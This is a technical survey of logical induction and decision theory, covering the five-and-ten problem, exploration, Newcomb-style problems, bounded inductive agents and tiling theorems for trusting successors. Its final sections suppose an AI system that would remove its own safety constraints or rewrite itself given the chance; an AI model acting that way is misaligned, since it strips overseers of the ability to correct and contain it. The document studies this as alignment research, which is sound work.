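Garrabrant's agent chooses between 5 and 10 each day, and its utility is its choice divided by 10. Taking 10 is plainly better. On day n the agent follows the rule:

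- take 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10);
- otherwise take 10.

The diagonal lemma allows the definition to refer to the agent's own action. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the agent takes 5 forever, although we would want it to learn to take 10.

The inductor is built like LIA, except that one trader starts with most of the money. This trader sells conditional contracts on the utility of taking 10 until their price is close to zero. It also trades contracts on the utility of taking 5, holding their price at about 0.5, which is correct. The agent compares 0.5 with roughly 0 and takes 5. By the next day the deductive process has issued the agent's action and its utility. The trader breaks even on the contracts on taking 5 because their price was correct, and the contracts on taking 10 are void because the agent did not take 10. The trader therefore still has all its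 money and does the same again.

Another trader may correctly predict that taking 10 would give a utility of 1. It can buy contracts on taking 10 for a cent each and would make 99 cents on each if the agent took 10. But the agent takes 5, so these contracts are void too, and the trader earns nothing from its correct prediction.

The criterion permits this because it forbids only unlimited profit at limited risk. LIA's weights are largely a free choice, so the rich trader may have a thousand times the weight of all the others combined. MarketMaker keeps the traders' total gain below a dollar, so the others can grow rich only if another trader loses money, and the rich trader loses none to them. If the deductive process takes longer than a day to issue the results, the trader can bet only on days far enough apart for each result to arrive before the next bet, and the agent takes 5 on the days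 of those bets.

The prices in this market satisfy every theorem about logical inductors. The sentences "Aₙ = 10" are all false and easy to list, so their prices tend to zero. Suppose the price on some day is a tenth of a cent. The claim that pays Uₙ if the agent takes 10 can then be priced anywhere from zero to a tenth of a cent, and any such price is within a tenth of a cent of the true value. But the ratio of the two prices can be anything from 0 to 1, because the theorems make pricing errors shrink without controlling the ratio of two prices that both tend to zero.

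### Suppositions that contradict a theorem

The agent is a fixed program that outputs 5, so it can be proved in arithmetic that it does not take 10. Philosophers call questions with impossible premises, such as "What would happen if the agent took 10?", counterpossible. Garrabrant and colleagues include sensible answers to such questions in their list of seventeen desirable properties. Their example is "What would follow from Fermat's last theorem being false?" In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, but a mathematician would answer that some elliptic curves would not be modular, meaning that they would not be tied to a special kind of symmetric function.

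While Fermat's last theorem is still unproved, a logical inductor can give the mathematician's answer that a non-modular curve would exist if the theorem were false. Suppose the deductive process has established that a counterexample to Fermat would produce a non-modular curve, and "Fermat's last theorem is false" costs 5 cents. The sentence "Fermat's last theorem is false and a non-modular curve exists" should then also cost about 5 cents, so the conditional probability of a non-modular curve is close to 1. Once Fermat's last theorem is proved, both prices fall towards zero. They might later be 0.01 and 0.002 cents, giving a conditional probability of 20%, and no theorem rules this out.

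Conditioning a logical inductor on a statement normally yields a logical inductor for the theory with that statement added, but this guarantees nothing about its prices if the statement contradicts the theory. In that case, no plausible world is left from some day on. A trader's net worth is defined only in plausible worlds, so no trader can make unlimited profit, and any prices meet the logical induction criterion.

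Keeping earlier conditional prices doesn't help an agent with its own actions, although for Fermat's last theorem one could keep the prices from a day before the proof arrived. If the agent takes 5 every day, the inductor learns to predict 5 on the day itself, long before anyone has traced the agent's program. As the inductor gets better at predicting the agent, its estimates for the other actions become less reliable.

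### Forced exploration

If the trouble is that the bets on taking 10 never come due, the agent can make them come due by sometimes taking 10. Garrabrant adds two clauses to the agent's rule, for some small number ε such as 1%:

- take 5 if Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε;
- take 10 if Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε;
- otherwise, compare the expected utilities as before.

The agent needs no random number generator. Like χₙ, the sentence "the agent takes 10" is true whenever its own price is too low, so its price stays at about a cent or more. The agent therefore takes 10 on at least about one day in a hundred, at times that no efficient trader can predict. On those days the rich trader owes nearly a dollar on every contract, and eventually runs out of money. The agent then learns to take 10 on all but about 1% of days.

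Exploration makes an agent deliberately choose badly in about ten of every thousand decisions, and one bad choice may be a disaster. The agent could explore ever more rarely, so that the share of exploration days tends to zero, but a subtler problem would remain. The agent can take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration clause requires it, and these two cases can differ in ways that matter, including how predictable the action is.

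Newcomb's problem shows the effect. In the statement given by *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), an agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a highly accurate predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent box, and nothing otherwise. Garrabrant's version rewards the agent for being predicted to take 5:

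Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000.

The predictor here is the agent's own inductor. With ε at 1%, the utilities are:

| What the agent usually does | Utility if it takes 5 today | Utility if it takes 10 today |
|---|---|---|
| takes 5, so Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) is about 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| takes 10, so Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) is about 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

An agent that usually takes 5 does well. But on the rare days when it explores by taking 10, the inductor hasn't predicted the exploration, so the agent gets both the large reward for being predicted to take 5 and the extra 5 units. It learns that 10 is better by 0.005 and switches. The inductor then learns to predict 10, and the utility drops to 0.011. Exploring by taking 5 doesn't lead the agent to switch back, because the inductor doesn't predict that exploration either.

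The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the opponent tries to imitate the agent and is about as powerful. The agent's exploratory defections are independent of the opponent's predictions, so they do better than cooperating, and the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually comes to predict defection, but the agent never connects this with its own choices.

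### Taking the rich trader's money away

In a comment under Garrabrant's post, William_S proposed changing the market instead. Before each decision, one would add new traders with enough money to keep the probability of every action above ε, and force the troublesome trader to lose its wealth. The agent would never have to take the bad actions.

Sam Eisenstat replied that this can't work, because a conditional contract is void if its condition fails. A higher price for "the agent takes 10" does not make the seller of a contract conditional on taking 10 pay anything. The seller can have to pay only if the agent takes 10 at least sometimes.

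William_S also asked whether a rich, hostile trader realistically represents what goes wrong. Eisenstat answered that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse exactly, so people analyse something like the worst case instead. He expects problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but calls the question difficult. Garrabrant's argument shows that some logical inductor leads the agent to take 5 forever, but it doesn't settle what happens with LIA's usual weights.

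Eisenstat also pointed out that this particular example has a solution based on proofs. The implication "if Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1" follows directly from the definition of the utility. If the inductor is modified to give probability 1 to whatever has already been proved and to respect the Boolean connectives exactly, it gives "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ is not 1" probability 0. The expected utility given 10 is then 1, as long as the agent gives taking 10 nonzero probability. Eisenstat regards this as an illustration only. An agent would want a logical inductor for decisions where it can't prove what each action leads to and has to generalize from experience, and the modification doesn't help there because it relies on such proofs.

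Agents that rely only on proofs also face a version of the five-and-ten problem. Such an agent may take 5 because it has proved that if it takes 10, its utility will be 0. That implication is then true simply because the agent doesn't take 10. The usual remedy, the chicken rule, makes the agent take any action that it proves it won't take.

### Choosing as if one did not know

An agent is updateless about a fact if it acts on the policy it would have chosen before learning that fact. In poker, a player who bets only with good cards reveals that they are good by betting. The player does better by deciding in advance how to play good and bad hands and sticking to that plan, even when another play would be better for the current hand. Garrabrant also gives the example of plausible deniability, where someone behaves the same whether or not they know a secret. This has a small social disadvantage,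 but it helps them keep a secret when they have one.

His formal example has a hidden bit bₙ, which is 0 or 1 with equal chances. The agent knows the bit when it chooses. A predictor doesn't know it yet, but is otherwise far more powerful than the agent, and knows exactly what the agent would do for either value. Let Qₙ be the predictor's probabilities. The utility is

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · bₙ · Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0)) / 1000.

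If the bit is 1, the agent receives a large reward for being the sort of agent that takes 5 when the bit is 0. Leaving exploration aside, the four possible policies give:

| Choice if the bit is 0 | Choice if the bit is 1 | Utility if the bit is 0 | Utility if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.0550 |
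| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

The best policy is to take 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1. An agent that maximizes conditional expected utility takes 10 in both cases and averages less than a fifth as much. When the bit is 0, the reward for being predicted has no effect on the agent's utility, so 10 is better. When the bit is 1, today's choice can't change what the agent would have done with a 0, so 10 is also better. The predictor foresees exploration, so unpredictable exploration doesn't cause the failure.

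An agent that has not yet learned the bit, but can work out that it will take 10 whatever the bit is, would prefer to replace its own decision rule. Garrabrant regards this preference as a bad sign for any decision theory. The preference is also relevant to whether an agent would approve of its successors.

A Bayesian agent can solve this with updateless decision theory. The agent goes back to its prior, the probabilities it held before any observation, and picks the policy that does best on average by those probabilities. A logical inductor has no such prior. It does not set its prices on day n by conditioning an original set of probabilities on what the deductive process has issued. The agent could use prices from an early day, before the inductor had learned the bit, but the inductor would have learned almost nothing else by then, including how the predictor behaves. Garrabrant mentions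 universal inductors, an earlier attempt to supply a prior, and says that they don't work for this purpose.

### Running other agents through a model

*Asymptotic decision theory* replaces the question "What if I took 10?" with a question that has a checkable answer. The account in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a post from 2018, starts with a finite list of simple agents, such as "always take 5" and "always take 10", and a finite list of models called embedders. An embedder is a function that takes in an agent and returns a utility, possibly with some randomness. Each day the decision procedure does the following:

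1. It discards any embedder that, when given the procedure itself, has an expected utility different from the expected utility in the real environment.
2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates the score of an agent that copies whichever simple agent does best there.
3. It picks the embedder with the highest such score and copies that choice.

In the five-and-ten problem, one embedder returns the given agent's choice divided by 10. Running it on "always take 10" gives 1, whatever the real agent does. The deductive process can carry out this calculation, so a trader who bets on 0 loses money, and the procedure needs no exploration. In the version of Newcomb's problem with the inductor as predictor, the right embedder puts the given agent both in the chooser's place and in the prediction. "Always take 5" then scores 0.105 and "always take 10" scores 0.010. If the procedure learns to use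 this embedder, it takes 5 and collects the large reward.

The list of embedders has to be finite because the procedure is optimistic. With infinitely many, one embedder could predict that a button gives one electric shock and then a reward on every later press, another that it gives two shocks first, and so on. The procedure would press the button and get a shock every day, since some surviving embedder would always predict a reward from the next press. The procedure also treats each choice separately, so it can't plan a sequence of actions, and it doesn't solve hidden-bit problems.

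One theorem in the original paper on the method is false. It was meant to guarantee that copying the best simple agent in an embedder does at least as well as every simple agent on the list. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to take, and the agent values one of the boxes at $10 because it is shiny. "Always take the plain box" would average about $500 against these predictions, because the agent's choice is close to an even split. The agent itself averages about $5, because the $1,000 is always in the box it doesn't take. The post suggests excluding such problems with a condition called regret-freeness. Roughly, an embedder is regret-free if an agent that optimizes for it would not have done better in it by optimizing for some other embedder. In 2018 it was an open conjecture that the whole procedure does well when every embedder is regret-free,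 and attempts to prove and to disprove it had failed.

### Inductors that play against each other

Conditional expected utility works better for an agent whose choices do not affect anyone's predictions. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* considers agents that use logical inductors, explore less and less often, and play the same game every day. It shows that the long-run frequencies of their joint moves approach correlated equilibria of the single-day game. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the players' joint moves under which no player, told only its own move, would gain by switching. Traffic lights are an example, since a driver who sees green does best to go. The proof adapts a 1997 argument about players with well-calibrated forecasts.

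It assumes that, in the limit, learning its own move does not change a player's probabilities for the other players' moves. This excludes Newcomb's problem and similar problems. The assumption can fail when one inductor is much stronger than another. Suppose an agent wins if it plays the opposite side of a coin from its opponent, and gets a tiny reward if both play heads. In equilibrium, the agent would choose each side about half the time. But if the opponent can compute all of the agent's choices except the exploratory ones, the agent learns to play heads every day for the tiny reward. A commenter asked whether the assumption had been proved in any interesting case, even for perfectly symmetric players.

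Superstitions of the five-and-ten type may also affect which equilibrium the players reach. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each most wants to go straight while the other swerves. Suppose a rich trader in one driver's market makes swerving look bad on even days, and a rich trader in the other driver's market makes it look bad on odd days. Each driver learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. The pattern plausibly continues after the traders have run out of money, because a driver who explores by going straight on one of the other driver's days crashes. The post sketches this argument but does not prove it.

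Work on programs that read each other's code has mostly used proofs. Levine describes FairBot, which cooperates only if it proves the required statement within a set budget, and presents logical induction as one way to replace this yes-or-no test with degrees of belief. According to the 2026 survey, nearly all such designs are unexplored, and the outcomes of some match-ups between programs are conjectured but not proved.

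### Tested promises instead of probabilities

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) judges the agent's choices directly, without using probabilities of sentences. In each round t, the agent chooses one option from a finite set and estimates the reward it will get, between 0 and 1. It then receives a reward rₜ. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't take.

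A hypothesis has the same form as an agent. In each round it recommends an option and promises a reward. One fixes a class of hypotheses, for instance all those that a program can compute within a certain time. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** The average of (estimate − reward) over the first T rounds has no limit point above zero as T grows.
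- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent has a reason to reject it. The reason is a set of tests, meaning rounds in which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended. The total of (reward − promise) over the tests so far must tend to minus infinity along the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

These conditions solve the five-and-ten problem. The hypothesis "take 10" promises a reward of 1, and every test of it yields exactly 1, so its record stays at 0. The agent may reject such a hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimate is therefore 1 from some round on. To avoid overestimating, the agent must then receive an average reward of 1, which requires taking 10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

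A hypothesis can promise a reward only for the option it recommends, so no hypothesis can bet that taking 10 would go badly. The closest counterpart to the rich trader is a rich hypothesis that recommends 5 and promises too much, but it loses wealth when the agent takes 5 and gets less than promised.

The construction implements this with an auction. Each round, every hypothesis bids the smaller of its promised reward and its current wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action, and keeps the reward. If a hypothesis with $1,000 recommends 5 and promises 1, it pays $1 and earns $0.50 each time it wins, so it can afford about 2,000 wins. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, for example 1/(t·i²) dollars for hypothesis i in round t. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so even a poor one eventually gets another test.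 But the total allowance per round tends to zero, and so does the average overestimation.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove five main theorems:

1. A program can compute a BRIA for any hypothesis class that a program can list. If the hypotheses run in time proportional to g(t), the agent needs only slightly longer, by a factor that may grow as slowly as one likes. It has no market prices to search for, because an auction only needs the largest bid.
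2. A BRIA can't be as fast as its hypotheses, except in trivial cases. If it were, one hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise 1, and the agent would never test it.
3. If an efficient program can identify an option that guarantees a certain reward when chosen, the agent earns at least that much on average in the limit.
4. The same holds for options whose rewards look random to any test with the agent's computing power. The agent learns to value them at their average. Offered a bet on remote binary digits of pi that pays $1 or nothing, it learns to prefer a sure 60 cents.
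5. When two BRIAs play a game, their long-run behaviour can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of joint play that gives both more than they could guarantee alone. Each always gets at least what it could guarantee with a fixed move.

The guarantee in the third theorem leads the agent to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor. The guarantee doesn't help when the predictor can't foresee the tests. If an agent usually takes 5 in Garrabrant's version with the weak predictor, a hypothesis that recommends 10 and promises 0.107 earns about 0.109 whenever the agent tests it. The agent then has to take the hypothesis seriously, and the large reward disappears as before.

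A BRIA also cannot be updateless in the hidden-bit problem. Suppose it followed the best policy, which earns 0.0575 on average. Consider a hypothesis that always recommends 10 and promises 0.010 when the bit is 0 and 0.109 when it is 1. Once the predictor expects the best policy, its promises hold in every round where the agent takes 10. The agent's estimates must then match or exceed those promises, which average 0.0595. This is more than the policy earns, so the agent would overestimate its reward.

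The fifth theorem allows cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where many other learning methods always end in mutual defection. It also allows outcomes barely better than mutual defection, so it gives little information about what two given agents will do.

Oesterheld and colleagues don't require low regret, where regret is how much less an agent earns than the best option would have paid, because they argue that this can require an agent to do worse. In one of their examples, an agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more than option 1. Taking option 1 every time earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, and never taking it earns 0.25 with no regret. Low regret would also require random choices in some problems, and they don't want rationality to depend on access to a source of randomness.

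The tradeoff is that a BRIA has no probability for Goldbach's conjecture unless some decision depends on it, and nothing guarantees that its estimates are coherent. The paper leaves open whether the definition can be changed to ensure coherence. The agent also considers only the current round's reward, so it doesn't plan ahead, and its guarantees hold only in the limit of many decisions. The paper conjectures that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor with pseudorandom exploration.

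### Choosing what to think about

Even an agent with a sound decision rule has to decide how long to calculate before acting. Garrabrant and colleagues call this ability decision rationality, and LIA lacks it. A reasoner that has it can focus on the claims that matter for a decision and think about them only until the right choice is clear. They trace the idea to Leonard Savage, who asked in 1967 for a theory of probability that accounts for the effort of thinking.

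Suppose an agent can take either a sure 60 cents or a bet that pays a dollar if a certain binary digit of pi is 1. Without calculating the digit, it takes the 60 cents. If it calculated the digit first, it would get a dollar half the time and 60 cents the other half, or 80 cents on average. The calculation is therefore worth doing if it costs less than 20 cents.

A logical inductor can estimate this gain. Let φ be "the digit is 1" and let m be a later day. The value of waiting until day m is

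Eₙ("max(Pₘ(φ), 0.6)") − 0.6,

which is about 0.2 if the inductor expects to know the digit by then, and 0 if it expects the price still to be one half. But the agent can't buy a calculation of this one digit. To reach day m, the market has to find prices for everything its traders deal in on every day up to m. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes a related gap, that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

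Oesterheld and colleagues state that no theory can tell an agent how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem. Their framework offers something weaker for decisions that recur. The options in a round could include "calculate for a minute and then bet" as well as "take the 60 cents now", with the cost of the calculation subtracted from the reward. The agent would then test hypotheses about when to calculate as it tests any others, by checking whether following them yields the promised reward.

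## Can an agent that reasons by logical induction trust its successors?

An agent that can rewrite its own program, or build another agent to continue its work, has to judge future decisions. A property of an agent tiles if no agent with that property would choose to drop it from itself or its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) compares this to a pattern of tiles that repeats across a plane. It says that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to alter the other's choices given the opportunity.

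Some well-known decision rules do not tile. Causal decision theory compares actions only by what they cause, so an agent that follows it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But before the predictor makes its forecast, the agent would prefer to become one that takes only the opaque box, because it would then find $1 million inside.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the tiling problem in 2013 for agents that act on formal proofs. They also required that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do, since an agent that could predict this would already have done the successor's thinking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers later developed logical induction, put the problem on its research agenda as "Vingean reflection", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

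### Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent performs an action only if it has proved, in Peano arithmetic, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. Write □φ for "Peano arithmetic proves φ". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then Peano arithmetic proves φ.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" as a new axiom. The larger theory then proves "not □φ", the statement that Peano arithmetic does not prove φ. It thereby proves its own consistency, since adding "not φ" produces a contradiction exactly when Peano arithmetic proves φ. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. The larger theory is therefore inconsistent, so Peano arithmetic proves φ.

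This stops the agent from approving its successor:

1. The successor performs an action b only if □Safe(b).
2. To approve the successor without predicting its choice, the agent must prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b.
3. By Löb's theorem, the agent could then prove Safe(b) for every b, including the dangerous ones.

An agent whose proofs are reliable can therefore never complete the second step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

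The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. If its own axioms include "whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true", it can trust a successor that uses plain Peano arithmetic. But that successor can trust only something weaker still. The first agent could start with a hundred such layers of axioms, but each successor would have one fewer and so could prove less.

### What probabilities change

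Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. One reason is that confidence falls when uncertain steps are chained together. If Peano arithmetic proves A and "if A then B", it also proves B, but an agent that gives each premise a probability of 95% may give B only 90%.

A logical inductor also learns a limited form of the statement that Löb's theorem blocks. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and any computable function f, and consider the claims

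if φₙ has a proof of at most f(n) symbols, then φₙ.

For each n, Peano arithmetic proves that if φₙ has a proof up to a given length, then φₙ holds. If there is such a proof, Peano arithmetic proves φₙ. If there isn't, Peano arithmetic proves that too, by a check of every string up to that length. An agent that relies on proofs would have to do this search itself, repeating its successor's work. A logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n tends to 1 without the search, as it does for the statements Con(f(n)). An agent that reasons by logical induction therefore comes to expect that a successor which searches for proofs up to a known length will reach true conclusions.

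Löb's theorem still matters when □φ allows proofs of any length. If Peano arithmetic does not prove φ, it does not prove □φ → φ either, so the inductor's probability for □φ → φ converges to a value below 1. An agent that weighs probabilities could act on a probability of 99%, but no theorem guarantees that the probability will be that high.

If a successor relies on prices instead of proofs, an agent can base its trust on the self-trust theorem. By this theorem, an inductor roughly defers to its own later prices, even very distant ones, so the theorem covers a successor that runs the same market for longer.

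### From beliefs to choices

Self-trust concerns the prices of sentences, but a tiling theorem has to show that an agent would *choose* to leave its successor unchanged. Proving this requires a fixed decision rule. The obvious rules for logical inductors give unreliable estimates for actions the agent doesn't take, and an agent rarely or never rewrites its own program.

The theorem also holds only in the limit, so it can't guarantee a sensible decision on a particular day. This is a serious gap if the agent has one chance to rewrite itself and can't undo the result. Demski and colleagues add that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences in finite time.

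A successor may also have different data or a different list of traders. The proof of self-trust relies on a trader that sells its shares on the later day at the market's own price. The trader can't sell them at another inductor's price, so the proof doesn't cover trust in a different inductor. An inductor could learn from a record of settled questions that another forecaster is reliable, but a successor that nobody has built yet has no record. *Abram Demski*, a description of his work by the research programme MATS, poses the general question of when one limited learner should come to trust another.

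### A theorem about short detours

Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, credits Sam Eisenstat with a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. The agent chooses 0 or 1 every day, and a known formula assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each infinite sequence of choices. Because the formula is continuous, later choices matter less and less, so the theorem rescales utility to keep the effect of the current choice from becoming negligible.

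Each day the agent substitutes the actual values of its past choices and represents its future ones as "whatever I will choose". It uses the inductor to estimate the expected utility with today's choice set to 0 and then to 1, and takes the better option. The theorem compares this agent with any polynomial-time program B that lists choices. For any fixed number of days c, the gain the agent expects from letting B choose for the next c days and then resuming control is at most zero in the limit.

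The proof adds one day of B's choices at a time. By its decision rule, the agent rates its own choice today at least as highly as B's. If B chooses today, then tomorrow the agent will again rate its own choice at least as highly as B's. Today's estimate is close to the average of the estimates the agent expects to make tomorrow, so it already rates "B today, then me" at least as highly as "B for two days, then me". Repeating this step extends the comparison to c days.

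These steps work only if the agent eventually assigns "whatever I choose" the same expected utility as the specific action it takes, even after a detour of up to c days. The proof also assumes a known rate for this convergence, and one of its steps about rates has only a rough justification. In some environments, the two expected utilities don't converge. Suppose an environment simulates the agent and gives utility 0 for the action the agent takes and 1 for the other. The agent expects 0 from "whatever I choose" but about 0.5 from each specific action, because it can't predict its own choice. If the environment keeps simulating the old program after a rewrite, the agent has a good reason to rewrite itself.

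The restriction to a constant number of days is hard to remove. A longer detour requires the agent's estimates to agree after more possible histories, and some of these agreements may take much longer to reach than others. Suppose the kth agreement holds only from day 2ᵏ onwards, and the agent needs t of them on day t. On day 1,000 it needs 1,000 but has only nine. The agent may therefore forgo a long detour that it could complete, because it doesn't quite trust itself to continue at every step.

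Program B must also be "blind", meaning that the agent can work out B's choices in advance, so B cannot respond to the inductor's future prices. An agent that compares itself with such a program avoids most of what makes trust difficult. Traders also receive the agent's past choices as input, because otherwise they might be unable to write down the sentences that describe its situation. If the agent remembers only its last few choices, the theorem covers only detours of about that many days. After a longer detour, the agent would assume it had made the forgotten choices itself.

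The known utility formula solves the five-and-ten problem because the agent can use it to calculate the utility of the action it didn't take. But the formula depends only on actions, so it can't represent a predictor whose forecast changes with the agent's policy. The agent therefore learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Approving one's own decision rule

Demski and colleagues start from updateless decision theory (UDT) and describe their theorems as "mathematical sketches". The simplest is about UDT 1.1, a version that chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. They assume the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, some other policy produces the same behaviour without it. The two have equal expected utility, so the agent never strictly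 prefers to modify itself.

They find this unsatisfying because one calculation has already settled everything, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust. The older version, UDT 1.0, is more realistic because it chooses each response separately and may be uncertain about its other responses. But this can lead it to settle on worse choices. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and knows which occasion it is on. It earns $10 in total if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It presses red if it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red.

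Their first theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that such traps never occur, which comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself. A second one has the agent reason about its own decision rule. Suppose a robot, on observing o, could solder its circuits so that it will perform action b when it later observes o′. The solder changes only that one response and can't force further modifications. The argument then goes as follows:

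1. **Fairness.** Soldering is worth as much as pretending to solder while already being disposed to perform b at o′.
2. **Best pair.** This is worth no more than the best combination of a harmless action at o and a response at o′.
3. **Faith in joint argmax.** The best combination is worth no more than the best harmless action at o, supposing only that "at o′ I will do my part of the best combination".
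4. **Coordination.** The robot is certain that its part of the best combination is also the response its decision rule would pick at o′ on its own.
5. **Knowledge of the rule.** The robot is certain that it will follow its rule, so this supposition adds nothing to what it already believes.

Soldering is therefore worth no more than the best harmless action. The robot only needs to know how it will choose at o′, not which action it will take.

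Demski and colleagues regard the third assumption as the weak point. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Suppose the robot estimates a utility of 0.7 if it takes one action at o′ and 0.6 if it takes another. Its rule will pick the first. But if the robot has not finished the calculation, it may give each action an even chance of being picked and expect 0.65 from following the rule. Soldering in the first action then looks better by 0.05. The robot's reason to self-modify comes entirely from uncertainty about its own calculation, the kind that logical induction is meant to handle.

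The proof also requires probabilities that can describe themselves. Reflective oracles provide this, but Demski objects that a tiling result based on them would miss the point, because an oracle can predict what any program will do, which makes it easy to trust a successor.

Logical inductors can describe their own prices without an oracle, but they don't yet support a suitable updateless rule. An early price list is almost arbitrary, so an agent shouldn't always act on it. Demski and colleagues use a coin-toss problem to show when the agent should use later information. If the coin lands heads, a perfect predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin's bias is unknown, with every value equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent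 would do after those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. Nobody has shown how to make a logical inductor treat the results of its own calculations this way.

The agent also has no probability for "my beliefs will be these", because a sentence that lists all of today's prices is much longer than any sentence the market prices today. Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction adds rules for such long sentences, which lets one treat each day's change of prices as ordinary conditioning on an observation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a tiling theorem would follow from this if expected values also added up correctly and belief in a general law carried over to its instances, even very long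 ones.

A later paper by Demski, *Communication & Trust* (2025), relaxes another assumption of *Understanding Trust*, that self-modifying actions are a separate class and always work. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), the later paper instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He considers this an incremental improvement.

### Letting the error shrink

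An anonymous, self-published manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to extend the UDT 1.0 theorem to agents with limited computing power. Its first step is to weaken the assumption of faith in joint argmax. The proof uses this assumption only once, so if the agent's estimate falls short of what it requires by at most ε, the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. In the robot example, ε is 0.05.

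The manuscript then considers a boundedly rational inductive agent, which tests promised rewards, and draws its estimates from a Bayesian logical inductor. It argues that the agent's average preference for self-modification tends to zero over many rounds. One version of the theorem assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in the other, and that some action at o is best whatever the agent does at o′. Another version drops these assumptions but requires the agent to commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, in a shrinking share of rounds, which an agent that makes only one decision can't do.

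The exploration version also assumes that each combination of actions has a fixed average reward. This excludes Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, where the reward for taking 10 depends on what the agent usually does.

Even if the proofs are correct, a guarantee about averages is weak for decisions that can't be reversed. An agent could strongly prefer to rewrite itself in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and its average preference would still tend to zero. Each modification changes only one response, and the successor uses the same inductor. The manuscript leaves open what happens when the successor has its own inductor.

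### Is tiling the right target?

A commenter under Demski's 2024 post preferred to study systems whose learning algorithm stays fixed. The algorithm could produce an agent that becomes very capable, but the agent would never rewrite the algorithm. The commenter put current deep learning in this category, and thought it might be easier to show that such systems end up with good properties than to develop a full theory of self-improvement.

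Demski replied that fixing the algorithm does not remove the problem, because people who don't understand what a learning algorithm has produced can't rule out that it contains an agent with its own views about self-improvement. He argued that convergence results are little help because interesting learning systems take too long to converge. The commenter answered that any good guarantee for the whole system would have to show that such inner agents are too well contained to improve themselves, but doubted that people could learn to train systems so safely within two decades.

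Demski's argument for tiling applies even to a system that nobody intends to let modify itself. If the system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers have to keep preventing it from doing so. He would rather build constraints that the system would choose to keep. But he has lost interest in trying to do this with Löb's theorem and a proof that each action is safe. He now thinks it better to prove properties of the system as a whole, and then check what happens when the assumptions are only approximately true.

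Tiling preserves bad goals as well as good ones. The theorem for UDT 1.1 holds for any utility function, so an agent that wants to do harm has no more reason to modify itself than a benevolent one. Demski and colleagues therefore distinguish an AI system's trust in its successors, which could preserve a good property, from people's justified trust in the system, which requires knowing which properties are good. Demski concedes that even a complete solution to logical uncertainty might not give much insight into the second kind of trust. He also expects that tiling results need much more work before they yield advice that isn't obvious.

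Another commenter suggested starting with a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly and a slightly altered copy that makes mistakes. If the copy had the same goal and could edit itself, it should restore the original program, and researchers could then gradually increase the difference between the two. This would test whether an agent can find and make a useful change, but not whether it can trust a successor whose choices it can't predict. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to search completely, so the copy could check every move the restored program would make.

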